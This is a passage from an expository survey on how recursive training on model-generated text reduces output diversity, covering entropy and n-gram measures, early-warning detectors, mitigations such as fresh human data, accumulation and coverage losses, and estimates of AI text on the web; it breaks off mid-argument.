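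Collision entropy can appear to recover whether perplexity improves or worsens, as two runs with truncated training text show. At top-p = 0.6, raising the training temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity rose from 11.6 to 37.3 times its starting value. At top-p = 0.8, raising it from 1 to 1.09 reduced the loss from 1.22 to 0.76 bits, and perplexity improved in four of five seeds.

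### How well the result holds up

Srivastava repeated the main experiment with five new seeds and an analysis fixed in advance. The changes of sign came at 0.906, 0.962, 0.999 and 1.032, in the same order. Measuring with top-p at 0.9 or with no truncation also preserved the order. The temperatures depend on the model, however:

| Model and training method | Order infinity changes sign | Order 0 changes sign |
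|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all weights trained | 0.927 | 1.035 |
| GPT-2, LoRA | 0.884 | 0.961 |
| OLMo-2-1B, LoRA | 0.940 | 1.020 |
| German GPT-2, all weights trained | 0.984 | 1.055 |
| Hindi GPT-2, all weights trained | 1.000 | 1.044 |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, T = 1 lies above the whole range for GPT-2, so richness rises there too.

The Hindi row is weak evidence. At T = 1 the average change in min-entropy was −0.0004 bits, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.64, so the change could almost as easily have been positive. Removing the Hindi full stops that the word splitter leaves attached to words raises the temperature at which the change crosses zero from 1.000 to 1.023, slightly above the crossing for order 2. None of the temperatures Srivastava tested in Hindi showed richness falling while min-entropy rose, so the pattern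 appears only by interpolation.

In Chinese, counting Chinese characters stopped being a useful way to measure diversity. Their share of the output fell from 85% to 0.17% at T = 1.25, and the model wrote fragments in the Latin alphabet instead. Entropy computed only on Chinese characters therefore describes almost none of the text.

The ranking can also reverse for phrases. Among three-word sequences at T = 1, the number of distinct sequences rose very slightly while min-entropy fell by 0.83 bits, because loops such as "haydn haydn haydn" made a few sequences very common. Across eight ways of dividing the English and Hindi texts, the change for order infinity was below the change for order 0 in 12 of 13 distinct measurements. In 9, the changes for all four orders ranked from highest at order 0 to lowest at order infinity.

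Srivastava trained models in ten settings, covering five languages, on text truncated at top-p = 0.8. Collision entropy fell in nine of them. In the tenth, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct lost 59% of its word types, yet its collision entropy rose by 0.47 bits. The rise came from a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. The penalty was set in the model's files, and the sampling program applied it by default. With the penalty off, collision entropy fell in this setting too, by 1.18 bits, and the model lost 86% of its word types.

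### Phrase counts and overlap between texts

Many studies of recursive training instead report distinct-n, the share of n-grams that are different. It tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common phrases recur. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also uses a corrected version, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if a writer drew G of them at random from V equally likely possibilities:

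$$V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{G}\right)$$

The correction barely changes the score for phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so 10,000 random draws would almost never repeat. The expected number of distinct pairs is therefore practically 10,000, and dividing by it gives essentially the same score as ordinary distinct-2.

Self-BLEU, which rises as texts share more of their wording, depends on how the researcher divides the output into segments. In Srivastava's loop at T = 1, self-BLEU had no consistent direction when segments ended at line breaks, but it fell in all five seeds when segments were 50 tokens long. The number of texts can also matter. To compare model output with human writing fairly, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) draws 20 random samples of the output, each with as many texts as the human set, and averages the results.

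Distinct-2, distinct-3, the share of repeated four-word sequences and self-BLEU can miss a large change. At T = 1, all four moved by less than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, although GPT-2 had lost 43% of its word types and its perplexity had nearly quadrupled. In a separate run at T = 1, distinct-1 and MAUVE, which compares the output with human text, showed the decline by generation 2.

### Different words with the same meaning

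N-gram counts are also a poor measure of diversity in ideas. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked people to write sets of replies that always varied in wording but only sometimes in content. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set with varied content ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while another set contained five rewordings of "not much". Distinct-n could not separate the two kinds of set. Neural sentence-similarity scores did better, and human judges did better still.

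Tevet and Berant also found that n-gram scores track sampling temperature closely, and concluded that decoding settings mostly change a text's form rather than its content. Guo and colleagues likewise found that variety of phrasing fell far more than variety of meaning in their loops. A large drop in distinct-n at a low temperature may therefore overstate how many ideas the loop has lost.

Embedding measures, like the vector distances that Guo and colleagues used for meaning, address this problem. The Vendi score goes further and estimates the effective number of different items in a set, much as $2^{H_\alpha}$ does for words. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compare two sets of four sentences about a couple walking a dog in a park. Self-BLEU rated a set of near-paraphrases as more diverse, but an embedding-based Vendi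 score gave that set 1.9 effective sentences and the other 2.7.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compared twelve measures on larger collections and found that n-gram measures often give nonsense and shuffled words high diversity scores, and that embedding measures do this less. The reference ratings came from GPT-4o, which agreed with human judges about 81% of the time on a sample, so some of its errors affect the ranking of measures.

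Embedding-based scores also miss some differences, because they depend on what the embedding model treats as similar. A score for meaning would probably miss most of the grammatical losses that Liu found, since a passive sentence and its active version mean nearly the same thing. A newer method, from Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng's *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), avoids embeddings. It gives a base language model several texts in a row and measures how surprising each one is after the earlier ones. Any similarity the model can detect in wording, structure or content lowers the surprise.

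### Does falling entropy give early warning?

Perplexity on human text mostly reflects common continuations, which survive the first rounds of recursive training. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) argues that entropy should therefore fall before perplexity rises. In five recursive runs on simple children's stories, the average entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of texts fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4. Perplexity rose above five times its lowest earlier value, and stayed there, at a median of generation 6, after the entropy drop in all five runs.

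Zhang repeated the loop with GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, once with synthetic text alone and once with 10% human text:

| Generation | Entropy, synthetic only | Perplexity, synthetic only | Entropy, 10% human | Perplexity, 10% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
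| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

When training used only synthetic text, entropy dropped by a quarter over two generations while perplexity was still improving. How much warning this gives depends on the thresholds. Entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 4, and perplexity reached five times its best value in generation 7. If failure is instead defined as perplexity reaching twice its best value, it also occurs in generation 4.

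The run with 10% human text is a bigger problem for the method. Its entropy had fallen below half the starting value by generation 2, which would have triggered the alarm, but perplexity then peaked only 10% above its starting value and ended slightly below it.

*SIGMA* looks for early signs of collapse in embeddings. It measures how much of the embedding space the outputs fill, using the logarithm of a determinant, which drops sharply if the outputs stop varying in even a few directions. Over 50 generations, this measure fell by 151 when each generation restarted from the base model and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. If the logarithms are natural, the average spread in each of the 384 directions shrank to about 67% of its original value with restarts and 2% without them. A separate worst-case estimate fell by 142 with restarts but by only 2 without them. *SIGMA* treats such disagreement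 between the two measures as a sign of early collapse. That may be right, but it needs to be tested against text quality, because the worst-case estimate is a bound and could also stay flat because it is loose.

Category counts can also hide a loss in generated images. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained an image generator on pictures of clothing in which bags were the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The experimenters had added noise to the training images, which pushed other items into the bag category and real bags away from its center.

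Zhang, Du and Luhan forecast such losses from single rounds of training. For nine of ten generators of two-dimensional data, the predicted risk after six rounds was off by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behavior drifted between rounds, the error was 16 points. The method requires someone to define the rare category and its core beforehand, and nobody has yet shown that it works for text.

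A warning method also has to avoid false alarms. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* required detectors to raise false alarms in 3% to 7% of healthy cases, so that none could score well by raising alarms constantly. No detector gave useful warnings while meeting this requirement on stock-market or movie-recommendation data, and the paper's own detector never raised an alarm. The paper tested language models only in a side check, so the negative result does not directly apply to text.

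Srivastava compared five recursive runs at T = 1 with five runs trained on the same amount of human text and five unchanged models. Perplexity at least doubled in all five recursive runs and in none of the others.

| Alarm rule | Recursive | Human text | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 or order infinity changes by more than 1 bit | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| As above, or the two move in opposite directions by more than 0.2 bits each | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

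Adding the second condition catches every degraded model but also flags every model that learned from human text, because adapting to a few novels changes vocabulary too. In three earlier runs of this kind, richness fell by 0.64 bits and min-entropy rose by 0.43 while perplexity improved by 40%. Falling entropy alone is also a poor test. In 75 recursive runs that all eventually degraded, collision entropy fell by more than one bit in only 33, typically one generation after perplexity had doubled.

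The size of a change was more informative than its direction. Across Srivastava's wider collection of runs, the absolute change in richness ranked a degraded text above a healthy one about 97% of the time. The generation number alone did so 91% of the time, so much of what an entropy alarm detects may be how long the loop has been running.

### What a report of diversity should state

Srivastava recommends publishing several orders of entropy at a stated text length, along with an independent measure of quality. The report should also name the samplers that generated the training text and the measured text, and list inherited defaults such as a repetition penalty. It should state the unit of counting and how much of the output that unit covers.

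No fixed set of measures suits every question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses 25, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. A long list makes it easy to pick whichever measure supports a conclusion. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) guards against this by choosing its measures before the analysis.

The quality measure also needs care, because perplexity depends on the reference text. Of 15 recursive runs with the small model Pythia-160m, 11 counted as degraded on *Sense and Sensibility* and all 15 on *Moby Dick*. For code, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) checks quality more directly by running the generated programs, and it measures diversity and quality jointly so that broken programs do not count as diversity. A control model trained for equally long on human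 text is also worth the extra compute, because without one, a drop in vocabulary cannot be attributed to the recursive loop rather than to ordinary fine-tuning.

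## Ways to keep diversity in the loop

A developer can counter the loss of diversity in recursive training by adding human text, choosing which samples to train on, changing the training objective or using several models. Some of these methods can restore lost content, while others only slow the loss, which may be enough if the loop runs for only a few generations.

### Fresh human data

Suppose that a share L of every training set is new human text and that the rest comes from the latest model, sampled at temperature T. Take two outcomes with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 − x, and let $x_0$ be their imbalance in human text. While x is small, sampling multiplies it by 1/T. With perfect learning, the next model's imbalance is therefore

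$$x' = (1-L)\,\frac{x}{T} + L\,x_0$$

The imbalance stops growing only if (1 − L)/T is below 1, which means that L must exceed 1 − T. It then settles at

$$x^* = \frac{LT}{L-(1-T)}\,x_0$$

These figures are an illustration, not a published result. At T = 0.9, the threshold is a human share of 10%. A human share of 20% holds the imbalance at 1.8 times its original size, so a 51–49 split becomes 51.8–48.2. The last column of the table uses the full tempering formula to follow a token that starts at 0.1% beside two tokens at about 50% each.

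| Human share | Imbalance settles at, T = 0.9 | Imbalance settles at, T = 0.7 | A 0.1% token settles at, T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times the original | below the threshold | 0.031% |
| One third | 1.3 times | 7 times | 0.048% |
| 50% | 1.1 times | 1.75 times | 0.066% |

A share of human text that protects a near-tie can still leave a rare token at a third of its natural frequency.

Below the threshold, the imbalance grows until the small-x approximation fails, but human text still prevents total collapse. Under the full formula, with 5% human text at T = 0.9, a 51–49 split widens to about 90–10 over dozens of generations and stays there.

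Two earlier experiments are consistent with these thresholds. SmolLM2 kept most of its diversity at T = 0.9 when a third of its training data was human, well above the 10% threshold. Guo and colleagues' story loop gained little from a human share of about a fifth, which is below the 30% threshold for its temperature of T = 0.7. The two loops differ in too many other ways for this comparison to count as a test of the thresholds.

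Fresh human data can restore lost content, because each new batch contains that content again. But it is difficult to collect enough of this data and to know that humans produced it.

### Keeping all the old data

Accumulation keeps the original human text but adds no new human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated these stories, so even the "real" data was model output. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size.

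Under replacement, loss on test stories rose over the rounds, faster at T = 0.3 than at T = 1. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell at both temperatures. The larger dataset explained only part of this benefit, because models trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same pace still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation protected an image generator less well. Its test error rose slowly, and its faces lost details such as glasses while keeping broader variation such as gender.

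Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. If the first model's error is E, then after n rounds the expected errors are

$$\text{replacement: } nE \qquad\qquad \text{accumulation: } E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E$$

Round i supplies 1/i of the accumulated data, so its random noise shifts the fit in proportion to 1/i and adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/i². These additions have a finite sum, so the error stays bounded. Kazdan and colleagues also found bounded error under accumulation in *Collapse or Thrive*.

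The bound covers random noise, which points in a new direction each time. A bias that always points the same way adds up differently. If every synthetic round pushed the fit by the same amount b, the total shift after n rounds would be

$$b\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With a steady bias b in each round's outputs, the total drift is 1.9b after ten rounds and 6.5b after a thousand, and it has no upper limit. Low temperature is a bias of this kind, which is why the heat-death theorems predict drift even under accumulation. The regression could not have revealed the problem, because lowering the temperature there would only reduce the noise around the fitted line and make the error look smaller.

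Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, tested accumulation below T = 1. They began with a ten-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one, and a dataset of 20,000 symbols. Each generation added 5,000 more, sampled at T = 0.7 from a small network trained on all the data so far. Over 5,000 generations, the learned chain kept drifting toward one in which each state has only one possible next state.

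They then repeated the loop with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on novels. With accumulation, validation loss rose by only about 0.0001 per generation at T = 1, but by 0.0087, roughly ninety times as much, at T = 0.7.

The flat test loss that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at T = 0.3 does not rule out narrowing. Suppose that one training document in n is still original and that the model learns the mixture perfectly. It then gives any human document at least 1/n of the probability that a model of human text alone would give, so its loss on the whole document can rise by at most ln n nats. For n = 5 that is 1.6 nats, or less than 0.01 per token in a story of 200 tokens. Yet four out of five texts that the model writes would resemble the low-temperature ones. The LSTM's loss may have risen anyway because a weaker model blurs the two kinds of text.

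Accumulation also seems to depend on letting the dataset grow. Drayson and colleagues mixed in text from earlier generations but limited how much they drew from each source, and the mixing made almost no difference. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions. When T is below 1, accumulation slows the loss of diversity. It keeps the original examples, but their share of the dataset still shrinks.

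### How little real data is enough

Text from the web mixes new human writing with model output, and developers often can't tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyze this case for a Gaussian distribution of any dimension. Each round adds a batch of real and synthetic samples to the dataset, and the next model is fit without distinguishing between them.

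They prove an exact condition for the fit to converge to the true distribution. Let $r_t$ be the real share of the batch in round t, and $w_t$ the batch's share of the whole dataset at that point. The loop recovers the truth if, and only if,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\, w_t = \infty$$

Any constant share of real data, however small, satisfies this condition. The share can also shrink toward zero if it does so slowly. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ falls roughly as 1/t, so a real share that falls as 1/ln t still satisfies the condition, but one that falls as 1/√t does not. With no new real data, the squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its value after the first fit.

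Convergence can be too slow to matter in practice. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error in the mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone, up to a constant factor. Below one half, it falls as $N^{-2r}$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $r$ is the share of real data in each batch. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data when $r$ is 10%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when $r$ is 1%.

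Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated data. It improved on its first version at every nonzero share of real data they tried, though at low shares the improvement eventually stopped.

The theorem assumes that the model samples faithfully. Tempering a bell curve multiplies its variance by T, so in the same loop the variance would settle at a fraction

$$\frac{r}{1-(1-r)T}$$

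of the true value. At T = 0.9, that is 91% when half of each batch is real and 53% when a tenth is. Running the loop for longer would not close the gap. This formula is another illustration, not part of the paper.

*Context Collapse* cites a much more pessimistic theorem about regression, in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving with more data. That theorem concerns a synthetic source whose errors stay fixed, whereas in the Gaussian loop the generator improves along with the dataset and its errors fade. A model that always samples at low temperature is closer to the fixed source.

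### Selecting samples with a detector

If human text in the training pool is unlabelled, a detector can raise its share. Drayson and colleagues trained a classifier on human text and the output of 27 language models. It told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.986 on familiar sources and 0.943 on new subject areas with text from GPT-4, whose output it had not seen in training.

They did not delete the texts that the classifier flagged. Each text received a weight of

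$$w_i \propto (1-q_i)^b$$

where $q_i$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a machine wrote it, and b corrects for the classifier's tendency to call text synthetic. They then drew a new training set with replacement, half as large again as the pool, using no text more than ten times.

The weighting helped in most comparisons with training on the whole pool. At T = 0.9, SmolLM2's final diversity score was 20% higher when a third of the pool was human and 11% higher when half was. Its MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human text, fell by 13% and 10% in those runs. For GPT-2 with untruncated sampling, where the danger is incoherence instead of repetition, the weighting reduced perplexity by 26% in the half-human pool.

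In the half-human pool, the weighting worked better than using a perfect detector to remove all synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the resampled set was three times the size of the human portion, so the models also trained for longer.

Detecting synthetic text should matter most when it makes up most of the data. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, if 90 to 95% of each batch is synthetic and the dataset holds a million samples, perfect detection increases the effective amount of real data about a thousandfold. If synthetic samples are the minority, the benefit stays bounded no matter how large the dataset grows.

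A filter can also remove the wrong text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections of text by the variety of their vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and the disagreement among three small models over how predictable the text is. Legal documents, clinical notes and source code are naturally repetitive, so such a filter can mistake them for machine output. A simple cutoff flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, but better calibration brought the rate close to its target. Myakala and colleagues also warn that removing more text than was synthetic can do damage. In their small test, synthetic text had not reduced accuracy, so they could not show that removing it helps.

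Detection can restore human content that is still in the pool. It creates none, so it has no effect in a fully synthetic loop.

### Verification and human preference

A fully synthetic loop can still receive outside information through checks on its output. Myakala and colleagues summarize Feng and colleagues (2024) as finding that training on synthetic data recovers the usual gains from scale if something can verify the data. According to Drayson and colleagues, the samples selected in that study gave performance close to that of the original human data. But the code-writing loops of Song, Cai and Zhao ended below their starting performance whichever check they used.

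Verification filters out errors but doesn't preserve variety among correct answers. If a verifier accepts two correct answers, it leaves their ratio unchanged, while low-temperature sampling keeps favoring the likelier one. To preserve the other answer, the selection rule would have to favor it because it is less common.

Selecting outputs by human preference reduces diversity in a loop even at T = 1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model retrained on the outputs people choose comes to satisfy their preferences, provided that the choices are reliable, as Myakala and colleagues report. The same process reduces diversity. Suppose two outputs start equally likely and people keep one 10% more often each round. The odds in its favor are 2.6 to 1 after ten rounds and 117 to 1 after fifty. This is what the developer wanted if everyone agrees that the other output is worse, but if a minority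 prefers it, the loop removes something they value.

Quality filters can have a similar effect. Diversity fell faster in Guo and colleagues' loop when they discarded the least grammatical stories. According to Drayson and colleagues, Feng and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of rule, selecting samples with high perplexity. This should favor unusual text, but also nonsense, which has high perplexity too.

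Selection can increase the share of a rare output only if that output still appears among the model's samples.

### Ignoring what the model already knows

Some remedies change how the model learns from the data instead of changing the data. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) introduced truncated cross-entropy, a loss that ignores tokens the model already predicts confidently. They found that models are more confident on their own output than on unseen text, so the loss mostly ignores synthetic tokens without having to identify them.

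They tested it on two models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, over six stages. At each stage, the current model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added the same amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth.

They measured retained knowledge by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to a true continuation of a passage than to a false one. They defined failure as accuracy below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. On the oldest portion of the text, Llama trained with the standard loss failed between the first and second rewriting, while Llama trained with the truncated loss failed after about three. They describe this as a 2.3-fold delay, although they give 1.7 in their conclusion.

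The result is weaker on broader tests. After the last stage of training on Wikipedia text, the truncated loss led by an average of 1.7 points for Llama and 0.9 for Gemma, but it had already led by 1.9 and 1.3 points before any synthetic text entered the loop. Its average advantage therefore did not come from resisting recursion. Its lead on the knowledge test did grow, from 0.8 to 2.2 points for Llama and from 0.5 to 1.6 for Gemma.

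A method for preserving diversity has to be matched to how much the sampler narrows the outputs. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues analyze a bell curve whose variance shrinks by a fixed factor each round, while training ignores the samples nearest the mean. By their formula, ignoring the central 10% of samples cancels a 10% loss of variance, but ignoring the central 20% makes the variance grow by 12% a round. In their simulation, one threshold delayed collapse considerably, and a slightly lower one could make the variance explode or vanish early.

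They did not measure the variety of the text. In Sumit and colleagues' question-answering loop, truncated cross-entropy only slightly raised the entropy kept each round. The available evidence therefore shows a slower loss.

### Training for coverage

Standard training gives every token in the data the same weight. One of the losses that Verine and colleagues study gives more weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely:

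$$-\sum_i p_i\,\bar q_i^{\,1-\alpha}\log q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a token's frequency in the training text and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it. The bar means training treats the weight as a constant during each update. At α = 1, this is the standard loss. At α = 1.4, a token with 1% probability gets almost five times the weight of one with 50%.

The connection with temperature becomes clear from the point where the average update is zero. There, $q_i$ is proportional to $p_i\,q_i^{1-\alpha}$, which gives

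$$q_i \propto p_i^{1/\alpha}$$

A flexible model with unlimited data would therefore learn the training distribution at temperature α. In a recursive loop, setting α = 1/T would exactly cancel the effect of sampling at temperature T. For example, α ≈ 1.11 would offset T = 0.9. This follows from the formula, but Verine and colleagues did not test their losses in a loop.

In single-round experiments, Verine and colleagues found that widening coverage can reduce precision. They trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo to write stories. With α = 1.4, recall (the share of human stories that the output covers) rose from 8.9% to 11.9%, but precision (the share of output that resembles human stories) fell from 81.4% to 54.2%. Another of their losses raised recall to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged at 81.3%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same loss raised recall from 4.4%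 to 26.9% but lowered precision from 83.3% to 57.1%. They add that these losses can be less stable than the standard one.

A coverage loss can restore a rare token to its earlier frequency by reweighting the examples that remain in the training text. This doesn't work if truncation or a small sample has removed every example.

### Training a higher temperature back into the model

A developer can also repair a model after it has sharpened. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) does this for models that reinforcement learning has made too predictable at mathematics. The procedure works as follows:

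1. The model writes solutions by sampling from its current distribution.
2. At every token, a copy of the model's logits divided by 1.2 gives a flatter target distribution.
3. Training moves the model's whole distribution toward that target.
4. The process repeats with the updated model until entropy has recovered, and reinforcement learning then resumes.

The target keeps the model's own alternatives in their existing order but narrows the gaps between them. In a small Qwen3 model, the ten most likely tokens were almost the same before and after. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions also held steady as entropy rose.

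The researchers compared this with continuing the training unchanged and with raising only the temperature at which the model sampled its practice solutions. The table gives average results on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No change | 29.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sampling at T = 1.2 | 30.9% | 44.7% |
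| Qwen3-4B | Higher temperature trained in | 31.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | No change | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sampling at T = 1.2 | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Higher temperature trained in | 36.6% | 54.7% |

The procedure needs a stopping point because each update starts from a model that the previous one flattened. When the researchers applied it to models that still had high entropy, entropy rose uncontrollably within a few steps. They tested only one round of repair, so it is unknown whether the method would keep working if a loop sharpened the model repeatedly.

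Of the training changes, this one comes closest to reversing pure tempering, which makes alternatives less likely but removes none of them. It changes the model's weights, whereas the recalibration of Sumit and colleagues divides the logits after training. It still relies on the model's existing ranking of tokens, so it will not usefully restore an alternative that the model has lost or now ranks among thousands of unsuitable tokens.

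Benati and colleagues apply a similar idea throughout the loop. Their "dreaming" method adds a second loss, computed on samples the model generates at a temperature above 1. In the ten-state Markov chain, this stopped the drift for all 5,000 generations, even though the ordinary synthetic data was still sampled at T = 0.7. The chain settled somewhat away from the true one because its dependence on past states faded too quickly. The LSTM's validation loss also stayed flat.

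The results for GPT-2 were worse. Benati and colleagues ran 15 generations at T = 0.8, and perplexity on human text ended near 980 with the extra loss term and near 1,960 without it. A model with a perplexity of 980 is still of no practical use, so for language models of this kind the method so far only slows the decline. It also needed about twice as much text generation per training step.

### Using several models

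In a December 2025 study, Hodel and West asked whether a group of models resists collapse better than a single model. They divided a set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each round, every model wrote continuations of its own share. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output and divided it equally for the next round of training. The total amount of data was the same for every group size.

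A single model did best at first because it saw all the human text, but it then got worse quickly. When perplexity was averaged over the rounds so far, a single OPT-125M had the lowest for up to three rounds, and a single GPT-2 for up to two. Over ten rounds, groups of four models did best in both families. The best number of models was still rising when Hodel and West extended the OPT runs to twenty rounds. With a larger, 350-million-parameter OPT model, the best number reached sixteen within ten rounds.

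Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with human text reduced the differences but hardly changed the best number of models. Temperature also had little effect on that number, but at T = 2 the sixteen-model group did much worse than it had with beam search.

Part of the benefit may come from training less on bad data, since each of the sixteen models sees only a sixteenth of the synthetic text. Hodel and West accept that this contributes but argue that exchange matters too, because one model can learn from text that holds nothing new for the model that wrote it. The sixteen-model group even improved over the rounds after a poor start. In follow-up tests, neither the amount of data nor overfitting fully explained the pattern.

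These results concern average perplexity on human text, not the variety of what the models write. A model can regain something that another model in the group has kept, but not something that all of them have lost. Sharing everything also makes the models more alike. If they learned perfectly, they would all match the pooled text after one round, and the group would then narrow as a single model does. Preserving the benefit would require something that keeps the models different, such as separate sources of human text.

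## Whether real training pipelines lose diversity this way

Commercial training differs from the laboratory loops in ways that should slow the loss of diversity. Developers pretrain a model on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, then post-train it with example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning. Text from earlier models can enter at either stage, but people, filters or automatic checks have often selected it first.

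### How model text reaches later models

Model text reaches new models by four main routes:

- Web scrapes collect pages that people wrote with a model's help. The developer doesn't know which sampler settings produced the text.
- Developers generate some training text deliberately, such as practice problems or rewritten documents.
- In distillation, a student model trains on answers from a stronger teacher model.
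- A model trains on its own answers after a filter or reward has picked out the good ones.

Training a model on its own answers comes closest to the laboratory loop. Distillation is a single step of that loop, unless the teacher also learned from another model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. A model in the network can train on purely synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable. It collapses if a chain of training connects it to a model that has no stable source. "Stable" here means that errors do not build up, so a stable teacher could still produce narrow text.

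Commercial developers disclose little about how much model text they use, but the training data for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes two of its versions. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including three of OpenAI's GPT models.

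A model's habits can spread to other companies' models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that developers have used ChatGPT so widely to write, rate and rewrite training data that other models imitate its narrow range of outputs, even if they had no preference training themselves.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive and major source of pretraining text. They used labelled texts and pages from before 2022 to correct for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

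Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) also used Common Crawl, with 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied newly published websites instead. It sampled English-language sites from the Internet Archive for the 33 months ending in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

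| Source | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawled pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All crawled English pages | July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |

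AI text is more common among new pages than across the web as a whole, which still contains many pages from before ChatGPT. The gap between 24% and 10% probably comes from how the two studies handle detector errors. Pew reports the share of pages that one detector flags, while Visokay and colleagues also allow for AI text that detectors miss. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on pages in other languages.

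AI text is less common in the sources a careful developer might favor. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 11.6% for the most central websites, those that other well-linked sites link to, and 27.5% for the least central. In its 2026 samples, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of .com pages but about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

A page in a web archive may also never reach a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers by generating endless linked pages of nonsense. Two Common Crawl archives held 36 of these pages. The researchers searched the corresponding part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset with more than 443 million documents from those two crawls, and found one. FineWeb's language filter rated that page as English with 98.5% confidence, although its text was gibberish. Fluent model text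 probably reaches training sets more often, but we can't estimate how much more from 36 pages produced by one tool.

### What today's shares would imply

The earlier formula for fresh human data gives a rough idea of the risk from web text. In that formula, the human share must exceed 1 − T to keep a near-tie from splitting widely. Suppose the human share is 76%, the share of pages on which Visokay and colleagues found no AI text.

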